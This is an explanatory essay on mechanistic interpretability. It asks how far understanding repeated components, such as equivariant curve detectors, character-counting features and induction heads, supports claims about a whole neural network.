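# What a few repeated components can tell us about a whole neural network

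## What is the inference from a few parts to a whole model?

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units and weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit affects another. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand, and the procedure adjusts them over a great many examples until the network does its task well. As a result, the people who build a network mostly don't know what it has learned, even though they know how it learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what networks have learned, through relating their internal computations to their behaviour.

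*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that thousands of hours of studying individual neurons had covered only a small part of a single image classification model. Language models are far larger, so anyone who wants to know something about a whole one has to infer it from a small share of its parts. This would be hopeless if every part were different. It is worth trying because researchers have observed that parts repeat.

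### The parts of a network

A neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design it then outputs the sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The output is the neuron's activation. InceptionV1, the image classifier that most of the examples in *Zoom In* come from, has a neuron whose activation rises when a picture shows a dog's head, whichever way the head faces.

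Many image classifiers have convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights (five by five, for instance) at every position in the picture, so a fur detector works the same way everywhere in it. Designers built in that repetition, but the argument from parts to wholes depends on repetition that emerged from training.

Most language models use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which each layer changes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analysed transformers in these terms in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks both write to the stream. An attention head carries information from one token's position to another's. For example, a previous-token head copies information about each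 token to the next position. An MLP block works on each position separately, passing its numbers through a layer of neurons and back into the stream. MLP blocks often retrieve facts, such as which city a landmark is in.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example that uses both. A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer's MLP block responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the score of "Prize" as the next token.

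Every component adds its output to the stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the final state is therefore a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field:

final state = initial encoding of the tokens + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

The sum is less helpful than it looks because each component's output depends on the outputs of earlier components, so we can't work out the terms separately and then add them up.

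### Features, circuits and motifs

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in a layer's activation space, which means a weighted mixture of neurons. Sometimes the mixture is a single neuron. Some features are easy to guess, like a floppy ear, but others came as a surprise. For example, InceptionV1 has detectors that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

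A circuit is a subgraph of the network that carries out some computation. It is made of components or features and the connections between them. One small circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars. Its car neuron receives input from window and wheel detectors, and the weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

A motif is more abstract. It is a pattern of connection that recurs in many circuits of one network. Olah and colleagues call one such pattern "unioning over cases". For example, InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other over several layers. Both pathways then feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way, an arrangement that isn't specific to dogs.

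Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. For example, one layer after the car detector described above, the network no longer has a neuron for cars and spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This works because an n-dimensional space can fit only n perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Later layers can tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Barez and colleagues caution that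 superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Experiments on the parts

To learn what a component does, researchers interfere with it and see what changes. Ablation switches the component off or replaces its output with a neutral value, such as its average. Activation patching replaces the component's activation on one input with its activation on another.

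Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If ablating a component spoils the answer, the component might have carried the landmark, or merely the information that the sentence is in English or that it states a fact. Patching can separate these. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one component's activation, and inserts it while the model processes the Colosseum prompt. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component deals with the landmark, since little else differs between the prompts. A patch from an Italian version of the sentence would instead locate where the model keeps track of the language. (Usage varies: *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as one kind of ablation.)

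Disabling a component and restoring it can both mislead when components work together. If either component A or component B is enough to produce the right answer, disabling A changes nothing because B still works, so A looks useless. If the answer needs both and both are corrupted, restoring A alone changes nothing, so A again looks useless. Researchers therefore have to ask separately whether a component is necessary for a behaviour and whether it is sufficient, because neither implies the other.

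### The argument from repetition

One of the argument's two main sources is *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues make three claims: features are the basic units of neural networks and people can understand them; features connect into circuits, which people can also understand; and similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they call universality. They describe all three claims as speculative and compare them with three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third proved badly wrong.

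The idea of a motif comes from biology too, where researchers look for recurring patterns in gene regulation and nervous systems. Motifs are appealing because, in the essay's words, "understanding one motif can give researchers leverage on all graphs where it occurs." Olah and colleagues thought motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run, but they wanted a good number of well-understood circuits first.

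Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, hoped that features would have enough structure to make large language models comprehensible, just as a large database can be understood through the structure of its entries. These models contain millions of neurons and, because of superposition, probably many more features, which is too many to study one at a time. But features often come in families whose members detect the same thing but vary in some respect, such as curve detectors for every orientation. If a million features fell into ten thousand families, and studying one member were enough to understand its family, researchers would need to study only one feature in a hundred. Most of Olah's examples came from image models, since superposition hides such structure in language models. He also pointed to neurons in language models that seem to respond to a particular token in a particular language,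 a family that varies by both token and language. He described everything in the essay as extremely speculative.

"Repetition" covers three things in this literature. Within one network, a motif recurs in many circuits and a family has many members. Across tasks, the same component performs the same function in several settings. A previous-token head, for example, might help to complete a set phrase and also to continue a repeated list. Across networks, similar features or circuits form in separately trained models. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A network could be full of families that no other network shares, and a head found in two networks could still change its function with the subject of the text.

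### The steps of the inference

Neither essay lays the argument out step by step. In full, it needs all of the following to be true:

1. Researchers have understood one part correctly.
2. Its other copies in the network behave alike.
3. The part keeps its role on other inputs and in other tasks.
4. The parts that researchers understand cover most of the model.
5. Researchers can work out what those parts do together.
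6. The result holds in other models.

Even a single part is hard to understand correctly. One difficulty is choosing the part. Neurons, attention heads and layers are convenient units because engineers built them, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks do not naturally divide along those lines. Another difficulty is that correlations can mislead. Olah describes a layer that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none for dog heads. A simple classifier trained on that layer's activations will still predict dog heads very well, and a careless researcher would report that the layer has a dog-head feature, which the network only computes later.

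In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. Ablation may show that a behaviour depends on a component, but several incompatible accounts of what the component does can fit that result. To choose between them, researchers have to work out from each account what else should change under the experiment and what should stay the same.

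Once we understand one part, we infer by ordinary induction how the others in its family work. Training makes these parts similar but not identical, and any of them may have an extra function that the one we studied lacks.

Finding a part's role on one set of inputs does not show that it keeps that role on others. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching gives no evidence about behaviour outside the prompts tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. Researchers change certain activations and the rate of refusal changes. This result supports a claim about the effect of that change under the conditions tested, but it does not establish that they have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will persist against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round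 the refusal).

Coverage is the share of a model's components, computation or behaviour that an explanation accounts for. These three shares can differ, since a model may rely heavily on a few components and hardly use thousands of others. Repetition increases coverage when families are large, because understanding one part then accounts for many more, but it doesn't help explain anything that belongs to no family. A correct finding can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may trace a fact about Paris to one MLP block and miss other pathways that contribute to the same answer.

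The argument is weakest when it moves from what each part does to what the parts do together. No kind of repetition supplies this step, because even a complete list of parts leaves out how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues accordingly treat the organisation of a mechanism as a separate question, which remains open after researchers have assigned every component a role. The 2020 essay acknowledges that circuits allow rigorous tests because they are tiny, and that statements about them are therefore "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior". It expresses the belief that, with enough effort, people could break statements about behaviour down into statements about circuits. It offers no procedure for doing so, and some critics hold that large models are too complex for one to exist.

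The last step matters only for claims about models in general, so someone auditing a single model can skip it. Someone who studies a small open model to learn about a large proprietary one needs it, and has to decide what counts as the same part in both. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a finding about head 1 of layer 3 in one model cannot be applied directly to another. He lists five properties that might carry over instead: what the component does, how deep in the network it sits, when in training it appears, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight or activation space it occupies. Barez and colleagues distinguish more coarsely between weak universality, the claim that models converge on the same algorithms, and strong universality,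 the claim that their internal representations converge as well.

### Four meanings of knowing the whole

How much of this chain someone needs depends on what they want to know. The claim "Every curve detector in this network works the same way" requires only that the account of one detector is correct and that the others are like it. Claims about the whole model require more, and they come in at least four strengths.

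| What one wants | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| A catalogue of the model's parts | A correct account of a member of each family, likeness within families, and enough coverage for the list to describe the whole |
| Prediction on familiar inputs | Correct accounts of the parts behind the behaviour, coverage of that behaviour, and a way to work out their joint effect |
| Prediction on unfamiliar inputs | All of the above, and parts that keep their roles on inputs nobody has tried |
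| A guarantee that something never happens | All of the above without exception |

Any of these becomes a claim about other models only if the result transfers.

A catalogue of features may be worth having even if it doesn't help anyone predict anything. Olah and colleagues imagined that if the strongest form of universality held, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" across models. But someone could have a complete list of a model's features and still not know what the model will do next.

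Predictions about familiar inputs are the easiest claims to check, because researchers can run the model. They are also the least useful, since ordinary testing already shows how a model behaves on inputs like the test set. Sharkey and colleagues give a stricter definition of understanding: the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal with the network. On inputs nobody has tried, a mistake anywhere in the inference from parts to whole can go unnoticed until the model does something unexpected.

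Many people who worry about AI safety would most like a guarantee, such as Olah's example that "a model will never lie". Machine learning results are usually averages over typical inputs, but a guarantee must cover the worst case, including inputs unlike any in training. Behavioural tests cannot establish it either, because they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Olah suggested that enumerating a complete set of features might let researchers reason about everything the model could do. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and made it conditional on solving both superposition and scale. It would also require far more than regularities among repeated components. If 999 of the 1,000 members of a family behave alike, that is excellent evidence about what the model usually does, but the remaining one could still make the model lie.

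## If a network holds many versions of one part, does one explain the others?

The best evidence that one version explains the others comes from ten neurons in the same early layer of InceptionV1. They all detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, but each responds to a different orientation. One responds to a curve that bulges upwards, another to a curve that bulges to the left, and so on round the circle. Nobody designed these detectors; they emerged while InceptionV1 was being trained only to put photographs in the right category.

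Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe many more families like this one, and they saw at least some in every natural-image model they studied. They compare this to reading a computer program that repeats the same function in many places. A reader who notices the repetition needs to understand the function only once.

### What equivariance means

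The name for this pattern comes from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in some group of transformations,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is an image patch and f(x) is a list of the ten detectors' activations. On the left-hand side, g rotates the patch by a tenth of a turn (36 degrees), and then we read off the activations. On the right-hand side, we read off the activations first, and then g moves each number one place along the list. Equivariance means that the two sides are equal. Suppose a curve gives detector 3 an activation of 8, detector 4 an activation of 2 and the others zero. After a rotation of 36 degrees, detector 4 should have the 8 and detector 5 the 2.

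Invariance is the simpler case in which f(g·x) = f(x), so transforming the input doesn't change the output. For example, a circle detector is invariant to rotation because a circle looks the same when rotated.

Members of a family can differ in scale and hue as well as orientation. InceptionV1 has circle detectors at many scales, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. It also has neurons that respond to a spot of one hue on a background of the opposite hue, with different neurons for different hues. Colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and orientation. The two variables interact, because either swapping the hues or rotating the detector 180 degrees turns a detector for green on the left and purple on the right into a detector for the reverse.

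### How much the symmetry saves

Ten neurons could behave alike even if the network had built each of them differently. In that case we could predict what the other nine respond to after studying one, but we would still have to work out ten mechanisms. Olah and colleagues found that the weights have the same symmetry, at least approximately:

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b))

W(a→b) stands for the weights from neuron a in one layer to neuron b in the next. T replaces each neuron with another member of its family, such as the curve detector rotated 36 degrees further. The equation means that the weights depend on how a and b are related, not on which pair they are.

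The layer before the ten detectors contains cruder curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights, called a kernel, connects each early detector to each late one. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues looked at the kernel between an early and a late detector of the same orientation. The positive weights formed an arc in the shape of the curve, so the late detector responds when the early one finds a short stretch of curve at each point along the arc. The weights from an early detector of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. The whole arrangement rotates with the orientation of the late detector.

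An idealised example shows how much work this saves. Suppose there are exactly ten early and ten late detectors, evenly spaced. That makes 100 pairs with 25 weights each, or 2,500 weights. Now number the orientations from 0 to 9 and suppose that each kernel depends only on relative orientation, apart from its own rotation:

K(i→j) = K(0→j−i), rotated by i × 36°

where we count j−i round the circle. It can take only ten values, so ten kernels, with 250 weights between them, fix all 100. Anyone who has worked out how the early detectors feed one late detector can derive the other nine.

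In general, two families of n members each have n² kernels between them, and the symmetry reduces these to n. The saving grows with the size of the families, from half the work for pairs of mirror images to nine-tenths for sets of ten rotated copies.

Real weights can't follow the rule exactly. A square grid fits onto itself only after quarter turns, so rotating the weights by 36 degrees puts some of them between squares. When Olah and colleagues illustrated the symmetry with real curve detectors, they used four that lie 90 degrees apart, which they acknowledged choosing to make the circuit as simple as possible. The circuits for other curve detectors are presumably messier. *Zoom In* also describes the role of many smaller weights leading into the curve detectors as not understood.

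The repetition extends beyond single families. The network builds its high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, from inputs that don't depend on orientation. The pattern of weights rotates from each detector to the next. Elsewhere, the network combines colour-contrast detectors of different orientations into neurons that detect a spot on a contrasting background and don't depend on orientation. This circuit has the same pattern of weights with inputs and outputs swapped, so someone who understands either circuit already understands most of the other, even though the two deal with different properties of the image.

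### Tests of the curve detectors

To check that the ten neurons detect the same thing, researchers gradually rotated pictures that strongly excite one of them. As that neuron's activation fell, the detector for the next orientation began to respond. Together, the ten covered the full 360 degrees. If they were neurons that respond to assorted curved objects (one to cups, say, and another to wheels), there would be no reason for one to start responding as another's activation fell. The experiment gives little information about how the network computes their responses, though.

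In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how a network detects curves by building curve detectors by hand. They read an algorithm off the learned weights, then set all the weights of a new network themselves instead of training it. When they showed both networks drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded approximately as the learned ones did. Their account was good enough to rebuild the circuit from, which is a much higher standard than plausibility. But drawn curves are far simpler than photographs, and two circuits can produce similar outputs on one set of inputs while computing them differently.

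The most unusual test used a network with the symmetry built in. Convolutional layers already share weights between positions in the picture, and a network can be made to share them between orientations too. Olah and colleagues trained a network of this kind, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, on the same photographs. Half of its neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. In the layer corresponding to the one with the ten curve detectors, the new network learned analogues of several large families from InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and the direction in which fur parts.

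The architecture guaranteed the copies, so the only evidence is which features filled the sets. Researchers who sort neurons into families by eye can easily fool themselves, but if the families in InceptionV1 had been imaginary, it would be odd for the same ones to form here. Olah and colleagues count this as a successful, non-trivial prediction. However, the match is qualitative, and the network's accuracy was abysmal, which they attribute to having made no effort to tune it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a good classifier could rely on exact copies or needs the irregularities that InceptionV1 learned.

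### Where the families run out

Olah and colleagues acknowledge limits to this approach. Researchers have to find the families before they can benefit from them, which took a lot of close study of neurons. Some families are missing members, and a neuron may be wired slightly differently from the rest of its family or have a small exception. A short description of the network becomes less accurate if it omits such exceptions and longer if it includes them.

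Rotated copies become less common after the early layers. In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs are common instead, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left or right. Some families vary in ways that aren't geometric. One dog head detector has long-snouted and short-snouted versions, and another feature has human and dog versions. No simple operation on a picture turns a person into a dog, so the rotation test has no equivalent here. There is also no rule for deriving one neuron's weights from the other's. Knowing one member of such a family suggests what the others do, but we still have to check each one.

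In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found at least some of the missing curve detectors, for orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that learns to represent a layer's activations with a few active features out of many. An SAE can pick out a feature that the original network spreads over several neurons.

Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a fault of the SAE, so trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the leftover feature grew weaker and the two ordinary ones grew stronger. This suggests that superposition had hidden some members of the curve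 detector family, which is probably the best studied in any network. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents these cases as examples, not a systematic survey.

Software can also do some of the searching. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, showed InceptionV1 each image in 32 versions, made up of 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. An auxiliary network then learned to predict the activations for all 32 from the activations for the original. Each feature it learned has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version, so rotating or flipping a feature amounts to rearranging its blocks. To compare two features, Gorton tries every such rearrangement and keeps the best match:

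similarity(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g·fⱼ)

where cos is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Two perfect copies at different orientations would score 1. When Gorton grouped features by this score, the clusters largely matched the families that earlier researchers had proposed by hand, and they were more distinct than those from an ordinary SAE. The blocks also show what symmetry each feature has. A curve detector's blocks match again only after a full turn, but a line detector's match after half a turn.

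This method works only if the researcher knows the transformation in advance. The same is true of the method in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which is a neat solution for rotations. The paper observes that an ordinary SAE needs more features when inputs are symmetric, because it has to learn the transformed versions separately. If the SAE is too narrow for that, it learns features that don't match the true ones. The paper's method instead learns a single invariant set of features and, separately, a linear rule for how transforming the input changes the activations.

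### Families in language models

Text has no obvious equivalent of rotation. The token-and-language neurons that Olah pointed to may form a family, but a less helpful one than the curve detectors. We can work out the weights of one curve detector by rotating those of another, but we can't use the neuron for a German word to work out which inputs should excite the neuron for its French translation, because vocabulary is mostly arbitrary.

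A closer counterpart to the curve detectors appears in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. The researchers work at Anthropic, which made the model. Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model must compute how many characters the line already holds, how wide the document's lines are, and whether the next word will fit. The input doesn't give any of this directly, because tokens aren't labelled with their lengths.

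Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break. Each is active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one feature and about 45 to 65 for another. For most counts, two features are active at once, and the ranges widen as the count increases. The researchers liken the features to curve detectors because in both cases a few detectors together cover a continuous variable.

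The researchers then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold. The ten features sit at intervals along it, and mixtures of neighbouring features reproduce all 150 points well. The model uses this representation to predict line breaks. When the researchers ablated it, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activation for the true count with the average for a different count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

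The model compares the count with the line width in a way that resembles the symmetry in the curve circuits. The possible line widths lie on a curve similar to the one for counts, and some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The same head can therefore detect that a line is nearly full whether lines are short or long. As with the kernels in the idealised example, the result depends on the difference between two positions, so a researcher doesn't have to study each pair of count and width.

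Here too, the team studied one of these heads and correctly predicted that the model would need others. A single head's output varies almost along a straight line, and the one they studied gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The other heads rotate the curves by different amounts, so the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes values that no single head can. I find this more impressive than a prediction that the remaining heads would be copies, because it required explaining what the heads achieve together.

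The features in this family differ in more than the character count they prefer. Gurnee and colleagues describe three that all respond at around 20 to 45 characters. One does so whatever the line width, another mainly when lines are long, and the third mainly near the end of the line. Someone who studied only the first and assumed that the rest differed only in their preferred count would get the other two wrong.

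Finding the family was hard too. The researchers first tested directly for the quantities they expected, with little success. Once they had the features, they saw dozens loosely related to line breaks, but couldn't tell how they differed until they ran the model on artificial text. The same study reports families for the row and column of a cell in a table, so counting characters isn't the only example.

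### Curves without clear members

Similar shapes occur in other models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature, an age or a colour. The activations for days formed a loop, and those for colours a curved surface. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output smoothly, so these shapes affect its behaviour.

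The same work helps explain why people who inspect features one at a time rarely notice such families. An SAE could represent a curve with a small group of features that are all active at every point on it, or with features that each cover their own stretch, as the character-counting features do. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs usually produce a messy mix of the two, with many redundant features. Some respond to one stretch and some to much of the curve. Each feature is only part of the representation and may make little sense by itself. Separate training runs can also divide the same curve differently, with equally good results.

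This complicates the idea of learning about a family from one member. If the model represents a continuous curve, the number of features along it may depend more on the SAE than on the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the counting curve in much the same way, so that division seems to reflect something real in the model. Other divisions may not, and in those cases we need to understand the curve as a whole. Bhalla and colleagues search for such curves without knowing the variable beforehand, by looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Their method recovered known shapes and some new ones, though they consider it unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

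Families that vary in two respects pose a further problem, because one can't assume that the two variables combine in the obvious way. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies representations that depend on both a mean and a standard deviation. The researchers used one series of activations in which only the mean changed, and another in which only the standard deviation changed, to estimate the activations for every combination. Their estimates didn't match the real ones, though a cleverer method than simple interpolation might have worked. The colour-contrast detectors in InceptionV1 also have interacting variables, but researchers understood that interaction because they could see it in the geometry of the image.

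### Are images a special case?

Superposition plausibly explains why researchers took longer to find families in language models. Unrelated features are the easiest to store in the same neurons, so a language model's neuron tends to respond to members of several families, and each family's members are scattered across neurons. Olah expected the families to show up once researchers could undo superposition, and the counting features and the missing curve detectors that Gorton found give this some support.

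But images are probably an unusually favourable case. A small patch of a photograph can contain a curve at almost any angle, so a network that benefits from a curve detector for one angle benefits from detectors for the other angles too. Whole objects appear in fewer orientations. Photographs seldom show dogs upside down, but dogs face left about as often as right, which would explain why mirrored pairs remain common in layers where rotated copies have become scarce.

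Language has some regularities of this sort. Tuesday relates to Wednesday much as Wednesday relates to Thursday, and Bhalla and colleagues build on earlier work that traces curved representations to such symmetries in the statistics of text. But the families that have been well documented so far mostly concern quantities, cycles and positions, which are also the easiest things for an experimenter to vary. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to parametrise. Nobody knows of an operation that would turn a feature for sarcasm into one for flattery, or knows what it would mean for the two to be copies of each other.

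## Can one small mechanism explain a broad ability?

Studying one curve detector is useful because there are nine more like it. A part can also be worth studying because the model relies on it for many different things. The best-known claim of this kind is about in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to make better predictions without retraining. For example, a model that has read a few English words with their French translations will often translate the next English word correctly.

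*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that most in-context learning in large language models comes from induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If the proposal were right, a mechanism made of two heads would explain much of what makes language models useful. The Anthropic researchers called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

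### How an induction head works

Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads a year earlier, in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. Suppose such a model reads A B C A B, where each letter is a token. The natural next token is C, because C followed B last time. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
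| Label added by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | A |

First, a previous-token head labels each position with the token before it. Then, in a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, B, with the labels at earlier positions. The label at position 3 matches, so the induction head attends to that position, reads the token C there, and raises the score of C as the next token.

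An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a list of numbers from the current position (the query) with one from each earlier position (the key). The key at position 3 can contain information about position 2 only if a head in an earlier layer has copied that information to position 3. Induction heads need keys that contain information about the previous position, so an ordinary transformer with one layer can't form them.

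The rule works whatever A, B and C are, so it also works on sequences that nobody has ever written. Researchers use this to find induction heads. They give the model s random tokens followed by the same s tokens again, and calculate a prefix-matching score for each head:

score = average over i of A(s+i → i+1)

Here A(s+i → i+1) is the share of the head's attention that goes to position i+1 while the model processes position s+i. A perfect induction head would score 1. To meet the full definition, the head must also raise the model's output score for the token it attends to.

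This definition describes what a head does, so two heads can satisfy it and still work differently. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an older open model. The first head there seems to pass on the position of the earlier occurrence, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

### The evidence from 2022

The team studied 34 transformers at many points in their training. Some had between one and six layers, with or without MLP blocks, and others ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They measured in-context learning using loss, which is higher the less probability a model gave to the token that actually came next:

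in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In every ordinary model with more than one layer, the score jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. The units are natural logarithms, so 0.4 means that the model gives the right token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the training loss. That loss is an average over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for instance, would hardly affect it.

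The model's predictions changed as one would expect if it had learned to copy. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two things that appear together need not cause each other, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

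new keyⱼ = a × keyⱼ + (1 − a) × keyⱼ₋₁

where training sets a, a number between 0 and 1. This does the job of the previous-token head, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. One-layer models with this change showed the jump in in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier than before.

The team's best evidence came from ablation, which showed that almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Ablations were harder to interpret in small models with MLP blocks, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers. The team had no ablations for the full-scale models.

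Olsson and colleagues gave examples from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended to the corresponding word when the model was translating between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also passed the random-token test for induction heads. The researchers therefore suggested that induction heads can match things that are similar but not identical. Such a head would complete A* B* … A with B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B.

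They graded their own evidence, and the grades fall as the models get larger:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also described how the argument could fail. The jump may be when a model learns the general ability to combine heads from different layers, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. Large models have more heads, so they have more room for these other mechanisms, which together could do more than induction heads. But the researchers pointed out that every measurement looked much the same in small and large models, and they would have expected some sign of a change if the mechanism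 were different in larger models.

### Two measures of one ability

The researchers' main measurement may have been unable to show the change. Their in-context learning score compares a model's loss at the 50th token with its loss at the 500th, and it was nearly the same for a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters, which they found strange. The large model predicted better at every position in the text, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the range that the score covers. The researchers suggested that the large model's later gains are harder to achieve because its loss is already low.

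Many people instead use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few worked examples, and they measure it by how often the model gets a new case right, which is called few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues discussed this measure but preferred the loss-based one because it doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher chooses. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, recommend calling the loss-based measure "token-loss difference" to avoid confusing the two.

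The measures can disagree because ordinary text contains so much repetition. In the training data used in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025), 31.7% of tokens completed a pair that had already occurred in the same stretch of text. A model that learns to copy such pairs will greatly reduce its loss late in a text. But it can't copy the answer to "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", because Cairo doesn't appear in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues call tasks like this abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive.

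### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as naming a country's capital. To find them, a researcher averages each head's output over many prompts for one task. The researcher then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and inserts the average while the model processes the shuffled prompt:

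function-vector score = P(correct answer, with the average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it)

A head with a high score can tell the model what the task is even when the examples don't.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 26 tasks to find the function-vector heads and a separate set of 19 to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it even more, especially in the larger models.

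The two kinds of head are hard to separate, though. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Removing many induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too. To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. When they instead kept the top induction heads and removed function-vector heads, accuracy still fell substantially.

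The result was different for token-loss difference. In models with 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models, but they ablated different models and did not protect any heads from ablation.

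This is good evidence that heads which only copy contribute little to few-shot accuracy in the larger models. It is weaker evidence that copying itself contributes little, because any heads that do both jobs were protected from removal. Other heads can also compensate for the removed ones.

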